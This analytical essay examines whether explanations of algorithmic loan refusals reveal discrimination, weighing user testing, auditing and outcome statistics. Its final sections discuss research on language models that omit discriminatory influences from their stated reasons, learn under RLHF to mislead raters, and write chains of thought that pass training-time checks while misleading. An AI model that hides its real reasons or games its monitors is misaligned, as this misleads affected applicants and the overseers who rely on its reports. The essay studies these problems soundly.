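The bank doesn't need to know which of its real decisions are unfair, because it plants the unfair ones itself. It can plant as many as it likes, so reactions to ordinary refusals no longer obscure the result. The test also keeps the main benefit of user testing, which is that it shows what readers notice, something designers often get wrong. For example, readers of a long letter may miss a sentence about the applicant's sex that the bank's lawyers thought was obvious.

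The bank still has to decide how much denunciatory power counts. Suppose it keeps its neural network and has to choose between Shapley values and the counterfactual. It takes the percentage of negative comments on ordinary refusals, subtracts $\lambda$ times the denunciatory power, and picks the explanation with the lower score. With John-Mathews's figures, Shapley values win when

$$44 - 11\lambda < 39 + \lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.42$$

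A bank that set $\lambda$ at 0.4 could say it had adopted the remedy and keep sending the counterfactual. If it measured the wish to contest instead, the scores would be $43 - 23\lambda$ for Shapley values and $20 - 17\lambda$ for the counterfactual, and Shapley values would win only if $\lambda$ were above 3.8. The threshold is about nine times as high because the counterfactual discourages so many challenges to ordinary refusals.

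The bank could avoid the weight by rejecting any explanation whose denunciatory power is below a floor of, say, 15 points. But user tests can't determine where the floor should be. Somebody has to decide how many people may overlook an unfair decision before the explanation is unacceptable, which is a normative question.

### Who reacts to a sexist refusal

John-Mathews also doubts that testing for denunciatory power would be enough, because it varies between readers. To show this, he assumed that a developer had already rejected the counterfactual for its low denunciatory power, and pooled the people who saw the points table or the Shapley chart. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary refusal and the second for the sexist one:

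| Readers | Wish to contest | Change | Negative comments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33% → 61% | 28 points | 34% → 49% | 15 points |
| Men | 49% → 60% | 11 points | 46% → 56% | 10 points |
| Higher education | 47% → 78% | 31 points | 46% → 62% | 16 points |
| No higher education | 32% → 36% | 4 points | 31% → 40% | 9 points |

He concludes that the people least affected by an incident, and those with the least education, tend to detect it less. The figures support the claim about education better than the claim about those least affected. Men wanted to contest the sexist refusal about as often as women did (60% against 61%). The change was smaller among men only because they were much more willing to contest the ordinary refusal. Denunciatory power can't show whether they missed the sexism and objected to the refusal for other reasons, or noticed it but would have objected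 anyway.

The difference by education is harder to explain away, since people without higher education contested the sexist refusal less than half as often as people with it. John-Mathews suggests this is because the two groups tended to make different kinds of criticism. An internal criticism uses something in the explanation, such as the applicant's five years of work. An external criticism rejects the whole procedure, for example by saying that a bank's decisions should be more humane. Objecting to sexism in the algorithm requires an internal criticism, and external criticisms were more common among people without higher education (43%, against 17%).

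That is plausible, but someone who has lost arguments with banks before may recognise the sexism and still see no point in complaining. If that is why people without higher education contested less, they might need free help with a complaint more than a clearer letter.

The estimates are also imprecise. If everyone answered, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 36 points for the gap between men and women (28 points versus 11) and about 8 to 46 for the gap by education (31 versus 4). If only about 30% answered, as the preprint's odd p-values may indicate, both intervals would include zero.

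If the difference by education is real, a bank can't rely on the test's average. Judging by the pooled figures, nearly 60% of these participants had higher education, so the average denunciatory power was about 20 points on the wish to contest. If only a quarter of the people a bank refuses have higher education, the average among them would be $0.25 \times 31 + 0.75 \times 4$, or about 11 points, roughly half the test result, because the test participants were better educated.

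Suppose a bank makes 100 sexist refusals in each education group and corrects every one that someone contests. It would correct 78 for people with higher education and 36 for people without. As complaints accumulated, the bank's decisions would become fairer overall, but the gap between the two groups would widen, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

John-Mathews therefore wants people to have equal capabilities to denounce an incident. Equality alone is a poor target, since an explanation that raised challenges by 4 points in both groups would meet it but help fewer people than the one he tested. Ranking explanations by their worst audience has a similar flaw, because an explanation with gains of 5 points in each group would rank above one with gains of 31 and 4. It would be better to set a minimum for every audience and let the bank choose among the explanations that reach it.

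### What a thorough test would cost

John-Mathews calls the multiplication of tests the price of avoiding strong regulation. The price can be estimated with the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the percentages who react negatively to the incident and to the ordinary refusal. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the points table's 51% and 35%, the formula gives about 146 people per group.

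Suppose the bank tests three explanations on four audiences, such as men and women with and without higher education. It plants five kinds of incident, in which the refusal depends on sex, ethnic origin, a proxy for either, private medical data or an error in the file. Each pairing of explanation and audience also needs one group that sees an ordinary refusal, as a comparison for all five incidents. That makes $3 \times 4 \times 6 = 72$ groups and about 10,500 people.

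Even this wouldn't be enough for the audiences that matter most. People without higher education made negative comments 40% of the time after the sexist refusal and 31% after the ordinary one. To detect a difference that small, the bank would need about 440 people in each group, or nearly 32,000 in total. It would also be making 60 comparisons, so even if no explanation had any denunciatory power, about three comparisons would come out significant by chance, and the bank could advertise those.

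If each participant cost €5, the smaller test would cost about €53,000, which a large bank could easily afford. Small lenders could share the cost by having a trade body or software supplier test a few formats for all of them. But the results might not apply to a lender that uses different inputs or words its letters differently, so somebody would have to repeat at least part of the test for each such lender.

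A bigger weakness is that a bank can plant only incidents that somebody has thought of. John-Mathews notes that none of the explanations in his experiment would detect unequal treatment if the model used proxies for sex instead of sex itself. A bank that planted such a proxy would probably find that all three explanations scored close to zero. That would be useful to know, but choosing among the three wouldn't fix the problem.

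### Leaving it to auditors

The second remedy doesn't depend on the applicant noticing anything. John-Mathews argues that once interpretability has a definition that applies in every context, experts can examine a system without consulting users. This could greatly help the refused woman, who might get a fair decision without understanding the model, knowing the law or having the energy to complain.

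Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, give another reason not to leave everything to her. She can use an explanation against a bank only if she knows what discrimination looks like and has the time and money for a legal dispute. They want people to have established ways to pass the explanations they receive to civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. Like Vredenburgh's free experts, such an organisation could spot patterns across many letters.

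An auditor needs evidence beyond the letters, and Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* lists the data sets, how people gathered and labelled them, and the algorithms used. The organisation has to record this evidence as the system runs, because nobody can reconstruct an explanation later without the right data. The paper also separates questions about how a model works from questions about how people designed, tested and governed it, such as who set the bank's limit of 0.55 and why.

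Mittelstadt describes a classification by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that could serve as a starting point for a standard. It includes explanations of the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data it used, and the steps taken to consider fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on society. A bank's letter about the length of a loan explains the reasons for a decision. If a regulator also required a fairness explanation, the bank would have to report whether and how it had checked for sex discrimination.

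A standard can be exact enough that the auditor's education doesn't affect the result. For example, a regulator could require that changing an applicant's recorded sex must never change the decision. The auditor would switch the recorded sex in past applications and count how many decisions changed. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented bank, half of them women, and 40% of each sex ask for long loans. Switching the entry would turn 200 refusals of women into approvals and 200 approvals of men into refusals, so the bank would fail regardless of how pleasant its letters were.

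But this remedy depends on how well the standard is defined. John-Mathews quotes Morley and colleagues' complaint that tools for AI ethics are either too flexible, which invites abuse, or too strict to respond to context. A standard of explanation can easily be too flexible. Suppose a regulator required every refusal to come with a list of the inputs and at least one true counterfactual. The bank could list recorded sex among the inputs and give only the counterfactual about the shorter loan, as its lawyers might already try to do under the GDPR.

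John-Mathews's counterfactual groups saw almost exactly this. The sexist refusal drew no more negative comments than the ordinary one, though more people wanted to contest it. A legal standard that allows this letter could therefore leave many readers unaware of the discrimination. Because the letter contains everything the rule requires, the regulator would have to test it on people to discover the problem, so setting the standard from outside still requires some user testing.

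An organisation may also mislead on purpose through fairwashing, which means explaining an unfair system in a way that makes it look fair. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) warned that post-hoc explanations can show no discrimination when the model does discriminate, and Fahimi and colleagues note that people can manipulate explanations to look fairer than they should. An auditor who receives only the explanations can't tell an honest bank from a dishonest one, so the auditor also needs access to the model and its past decisions.

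### Measuring outcomes instead

The auditor can switch the entry for sex and count the decisions that change without anyone explaining them. This suggests looking for discrimination directly and worrying less about explanations, which is a more radical answer than either remedy.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a general argument for this in 2020. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), she begins, much like Lipton, by objecting that the word "interpretable" is unclear. Like Babic and colleagues, she also distinguishes what caused an output from what would justify it.

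Her third point matters most here. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness, and there may be other ways to achieve that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, quotes her complaint that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space". It agrees that researchers should compare interpretability tools with other methods of reaching the same goal. For the bank, that would mean testing whether auditors with explanations catch more discrimination than auditors with only a table of approval rates.

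Discrimination through a proxy is a case where the table would probably win. Suppose the bank deletes recorded sex from its model but counts interruptions in employment against applicants. It receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men:

| | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 320 of 400 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Interruption | 180 of 600 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
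| **Total** | **500 of 1,000 (50%)** | **700 of 1,000 (70%)** |

Men and women with the same employment history have the same chance of a loan. But women are three times as likely to have an interruption in employment, so their approval rate is 20 percentage points lower. A woman might read in her refusal letter that she would have got the loan without the interruption. This is true, and a man with the same history would get the same letter. If she asked whether the bank would have approved her file had she been a man, it could truthfully answer no. An auditor who changed the sex recorded in her file would also see no change in the decision, because the model doesn't use that entry.

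The difference is obvious in the totals. By the same formula as before, an auditor would need about 90 decisions for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Checking these decisions, which the bank has already made, is far cheaper than recruiting 10,500 people to read letters.

The totals don't show whether the difference is wrong. The bank may reply that people with interruptions default more often. An auditor could compare repayment by borrowers with and without interruptions, but only among those the bank approved, who may differ from those it rejected. Even if interruptions did predict default, someone would still have to decide whether that justifies treating so many more women as bad risks.

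Fahimi and colleagues show how much can depend on this judgement. In one of their two invented letters, an employer rejects an applicant partly because she went to an all-female college. The connection with sex is plain, and they treat it as a bias that the employer can correct and the applicant can challenge in law. In the other letter, a bank mentions that the applicant has no real estate loan. She would have to know about historical inequality in property ownership to see any connection with sex. They consider this input a legitimate sign of financial reliability that accurately reflects an unjust society, so the main remedy is to change who owns property.

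They admit that the line is hard to draw. The hiring system could also be described as accurately reflecting a job market that favours men, and an organisation that finds its own system doing this may decide not to use it. So a bank shouldn't be able to end the discussion by showing that its input is predictive. But they are right that changing the model won't remove the inequality in the data, and that an explanation can draw attention to that inequality if readers know what to look for.

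Outcome figures can also miss discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses women who want long loans and men who want short ones, and approves everyone else. If half of each sex ask for long loans, the bank approves exactly 50% of women and 50% of men, even though changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. An auditor could detect this by comparing men's and women's approval rates separately for long and short loans, but with dozens of inputs there are too many combinations to check. A single true counterfactual about an applicant's sex would reveal the discrimination.

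In practice, an auditor also can't compare men and women unless somebody records each person's sex. If a bank doesn't collect this data, perhaps to avoid the temptation to use it, its outcomes are harder to check. Like Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes, an audit of groups gives the refused woman nothing she can use in her own case. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where people want explanations only to detect discrimination. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan says she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

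### Who controls the design

Both remedies depend on who carries them out. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, argue that the people who build AI systems have shaped explanations to suit themselves. Two of the three researchers drew on their own work with doctors who read medical images, and at first made the mistake they now criticise.

In their first project on explanations, Jin and colleagues followed the field's conventions and scored explanations partly on plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. Plausibility was the most common criterion in one review, used by 62 of 181 papers. Then a neurosurgeon told them he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the prediction, and they noticed that the prediction was wrong. They compare choosing explanations by plausibility to rewarding auditors for writing favourable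 reports. They think explanations should be adversarial, meaning that they should expose a system's faults.

Another of their studies shows how performance figures can mislead. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from scans. With the AI's predictions, the doctors became about as accurate as the AI (88%), and adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The doctors changed their minds only when the AI disagreed with them, and after seeing the explanations they were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Jin and colleagues conclude that the explanations failed to show when the AI was mistaken, and that designers should aim for explanations that do. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy figures might conclude instead that explanations are useless.

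Jin and colleagues find the same bias in the choice of audience. They cite a study of organisations that use these methods, in which most explanations served the engineers who were debugging the model, and few reached the people it affected. In another study, of 12 practitioners on projects for social good, many said they used explanations mainly to help get their papers published. Jin and colleagues think that funding, publication and convention, rather than bad individuals, favour developers over users by making some choices easy and others hard.

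The examples are good evidence that researchers have neglected users, but weaker evidence that power is the root cause. Convenience and habit could explain much of the same behaviour. Engineers are easier to recruit than people who were refused loans, and newcomers copy the usual tests because reviewers recognise them. Jin and colleagues would count such incentives as part of how power works, which makes their claim broad enough to be hard to test. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that claim, though. They want developers to ask whom each design choice is for and whom it could put at risk, and to study a method's limitations as thoroughly as its performance.

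If a bank plants its own incidents, it can choose crude ones that every reader will spot. If lenders dominate the committee that writes the standard, they can propose one that the shorter-loan letter meets. A regulator could reduce both risks by choosing the incidents itself, with advice from people who have been refused loans, and keeping the incidents secret until the bank has submitted its letters. An independent organisation would then run the test at the bank's expense and separately compare the bank's approval rates for men and women.

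## Explanations written by language models trained on human approval

A bank can test its refusal letters on people in a separate study, and a regulator can ask to see the results. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, select explanations in a similar way during training. The model explains its answers in ordinary prose, and people's ratings of earlier answers influence which reasons it gives. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans and explain each refusal, the explanations would have gone through a kind of user test before the bank read them.

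### How ratings select explanations

The usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

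Suppose a language model refuses the woman in the loan example and is equally likely to write either of two letters. Letter $a$ gives only the length of the loan as the reason. Letter $b$ adds that the model would have approved a man. If 75% of raters prefer $a$, the reward model has to learn a difference in scores that matches this percentage. The standard formula is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

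where $r$ is the score. A preference of 75% corresponds to a difference of about 1.1. If the third step works perfectly, the ratio between the two letters then changes to

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability of a letter before training, $\pi$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio rises from 1 to 9, so 90% of the letters mention only the length of the loan. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 81, and almost 99% of them do. A bank that ran an ordinary user test would send letter $a$ every time, and training with a weak penalty comes close to that.

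Raters can reward some kinds of accuracy, such as correct arithmetic in a letter or the right length for the loan. But a rater who sees one application and two letters can't tell whether the model would have decided differently if the applicant were a man, so she can't tell which letter is right about the model's reasons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward model has the same problem, because it receives only the text and so can't distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a rationalisation. A true account of the model's reasons scores well only if raters like it, and they are least likely to like it when the reason is discriminatory.

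### The answer and the reasoning before it

Many recent models work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only a summary of this text, whereas an explanation addressed to them is part of the answer. Models without a separate chain of thought can also reason in steps, but they write the steps in the answer, where raters see them.

One advantage of the reasoning text over a post-hoc explanation is that it can be part of what caused the decision, because the model uses it to produce the answer. But it may leave out other causes. For example, an applicant's first name can influence the decision without being mentioned in the text.

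Models also have less control over their reasoning text than over their answers. Researchers tested this with instructions such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, models followed these instructions in their reasoning between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%. The same models followed them in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. OpenAI welcomed the result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026). But later that year, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and predicted that more capable models would be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

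### Changing one detail in an application

Researchers usually check stated reasons by changing one detail of a request and seeing whether the answer changes without the explanation mentioning that detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with seven language models from 2025. The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another model suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one such characteristic. To vary sex, for example, it might change the first name or the pronouns.

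A characteristic counted as an unmentioned influence if it changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. To test the method, the researchers told one model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

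In the loan task, five of the seven models approved women more often than men with the same file, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex. Five models also favoured women in hiring. Every effect of sex that the method detected favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The invented bank does the opposite, but a man whom a model refused because of his sex would have the same complaint. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other features of the applications, such as female names appearing alongside stereotypically female occupations.

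Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation seems reasonable on its own. Across all loan applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

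That 12.4% probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. The size of the effect and its p-value imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these changes may be noise, because a language model can decide differently when it runs the same file again or an irrelevant word changes. If noise changed equal numbers of decisions in each direction, religion would account for only the surplus of about 90, and explanations of the other changes would be accurate without mentioning religion. But the model cited religion in only about 44 cases. Even if all of those were among the 90, it would still have omitted religion from its explanations of about half the decisions that religion determined.

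The noise also makes it harder to check a single refusal. An auditor can tell whether sex made the difference in the invented bank's model by changing the recorded sex and running the file once, but with a language model the auditor may have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

An explanation can mention a characteristic and still be inaccurate. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention. If sex did affect the decision, this statement would mislead the applicant more than not mentioning sex at all.

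Not every unmentioned influence is discriminatory. Two models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, and someone would have to decide whether a lender may consider the formality of the writing. Arcuschin and colleagues leave such questions to users of their method.

Researchers can also start from the explanation. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning text and checks whether the decision changes as the text implies. This exposes invented reasons, but an explanation that attributed the rejection of the woman's loan application to the length of the loan would pass unless someone also thought to change her sex.

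### What selection by approval does to the reasons

Arcuschin and colleagues didn't test whether training on approval causes these omissions. A model might omit an influence because its training never taught it to report that influence. To isolate the effect of training on approval, researchers have to compare explanations from before and after that training.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to complete sentences about people at work by choosing a male or female pronoun, and to explain its choice. In one sentence, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "___ service". The instructions told the model not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. The researchers then replaced "toolmaker" with "person". They classed an explanation as unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun only when the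 sentence named the occupation, but the explanation didn't mention the occupation's influence.

The model first wrote 16 answers to each question, and a reward model chose the best. The bank's procedure for choosing a letter is the same, except that readers make the choice. Stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, but the share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In a second task, the model was given mathematical problems with their solutions and told not to use the solutions. Selection raised the share of correct answers from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

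Next, Ferreira and colleagues trained the model on the reward model's preferences. For each question, they took ten answers and used the highest and lowest scoring as a pair, one to imitate and one to avoid. They repeated the training with an extra step. Whenever replacing the occupation changed the pronoun, they added a sentence to the answer acknowledging that it relied on a stereotype, and only then let the reward model score it. The percentages of unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task were:

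| Reward model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| Smaller | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% |

With the larger reward model, ordinary training increased the number of unfaithful explanations from about 43 of the 315 test sentences (13.7%) to about 66. With the smaller one, it made almost no difference. Selection by approval can therefore make explanations less faithful, depending on which explanations the judge scores highly. Meta had already given the starting model preference training, so the 13.7% is not a baseline for models without such training.

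The added sentence gave the reward model information that it couldn't get from the answer. This removed the advantage of hiding the stereotype, but it didn't reward honesty itself, because the researchers added the sentence even when the explanation had already mentioned the stereotype. The trained model also relied on the occupation less. A lender that must name sex as a principal reason for a refusal has a similar incentive to stop using it. The method works only if the developer knows which influence to look for and can remove it cleanly, and Ferreira and colleagues tried it on only two artificial tasks.

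In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) examined the judge's preferences directly. They used requests containing a hint that could sway the answer, such as a professor's opinion. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, scored responses that mentioned the hint's influence and responses that didn't. The responses that didn't mention it scored higher between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on which model had written them. Some requests included wording that could have led GPT-4o to penalise an answer for admitting the influence, but the preference remained strong for two kinds of hint without such wording. Chua and Evans had no access to the companies' own reward models, which may score responses differently.

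*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested people who had limited time to judge a language model's answers to questions and its computer programs. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they approved more of its outputs, although these weren't necessarily correct more often, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. In the question-answering task, more of them marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence.

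When the researchers trained the model with a more accurate reward, its answers became more correct, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding an imperfect measure of correctness. However, the study concerns whether answers are right, not whether they accurately describe the model's reasons.

### Where the comparison with tested letters fails

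When a bank tests refusal letters, it keeps the decision the same and changes only the explanation, but raters of language models usually judge the whole answer, including whether it is correct, clear and polite. In the mathematical task, the reward model scored correct answers above incorrect ones whether or not the explanation mentioned the forbidden solution. Among correct answers, it gave lower scores to those that mentioned that solution. A misleading explanation can therefore persist through training because it came with a correct answer, even if nobody preferred the explanation itself.

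This makes John-Mathews's argument harder to apply, because he assumes that people's reactions to explanations determine which explanation survives. If raters care almost entirely about the answer, training may have little effect on whether the explanation reveals discrimination. To measure that effect, researchers would need raters to compare explanations of the same decision, as in the example of letters $a$ and $b$, and then train a model on those comparisons alone.

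Training can also change the decision, which a test of letters can't do. If raters object to visibly sexist refusals, the model may learn to make fewer of them. But raters can object only to what they see, so the model may instead keep making sexist refusals and give other reasons for them. In the pronoun task, choosing the highest-scoring answers increased stereotyping despite the instruction to avoid it.

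The raters are also in a different position from John-Mathews's participants, who had to imagine that the bank had refused them a loan. Someone comparing two answers for a developer has no loan at stake. An applicant might value the sentence about sex much more than the rater does, because she could use it in a complaint.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can reduce the pressure on the reasoning text by leaving it out of the scoring. In much of today's reinforcement learning, automated graders, often language models themselves, score the results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning.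 OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change. They cover only this stage of training, not how a bank uses the finished model.

The rule exists because a model can learn to write whatever reasoning the grader rewards. Ferreira and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 in which developers checked the reasoning text during training and the model learned to write misleading text that passed the check. Penalising sexist reasoning might likewise teach a model to leave sex out of its written reasoning while still using it to decide.

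The rule limits how an explanation may be produced. Like the normative approach, it sets a requirement in advance, but it doesn't specify what the reasoning text must contain, and it is meant to help developers oversee their models, not to help applicants contest decisions. It resembles the legal rule against using forced confessions. A court can exclude such a confession without knowing whether it is false, because the pressure has made it poor evidence.

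Even if a developer follows the rule, graders can still score the final answer, including any explanation addressed to the user, so the woman's refusal letter would remain under the same pressure to please them. This grading might also change the reasoning text indirectly, since the same model writes both and may carry habits from its answers into its reasoning. Even reasoning that no grader has seen may omit what decided the case. At most, the rule would give an auditor a second account that training hadn't directly shaped to please anyone.

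Compliance is hard to check from outside. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning text during part of its recent models' training. OpenAI concluded that this hadn't made the text less useful for oversight, and the reviewer mostly agreed. A bank that bought one of these models couldn't have discovered the mistake by reading the reasoning, so an auditor would also need the training records.

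Some researchers propose the opposite, which is to score the reasoning text for its accuracy about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has a model write several chains of thought for each question and scores them with a measure of fidelity, $\mathcal{F}$. From the set $C$ of these texts, it picks the best and the worst:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{c \in C} \mathcal{F}(c), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{c \in C} \mathcal{F}(c)$$

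The developer then trains the model to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, just as in training on approval, except that fidelity determines the ranking instead of what raters like.

This proposal conflicts with OpenAI's rule, because the scorer has to read the reasoning. It also depends on how well $\mathcal{F}$ measures fidelity. If the measure tested only the factors the text mentions, training would reward reasoning that cited the length of the woman's loan and left out her sex.
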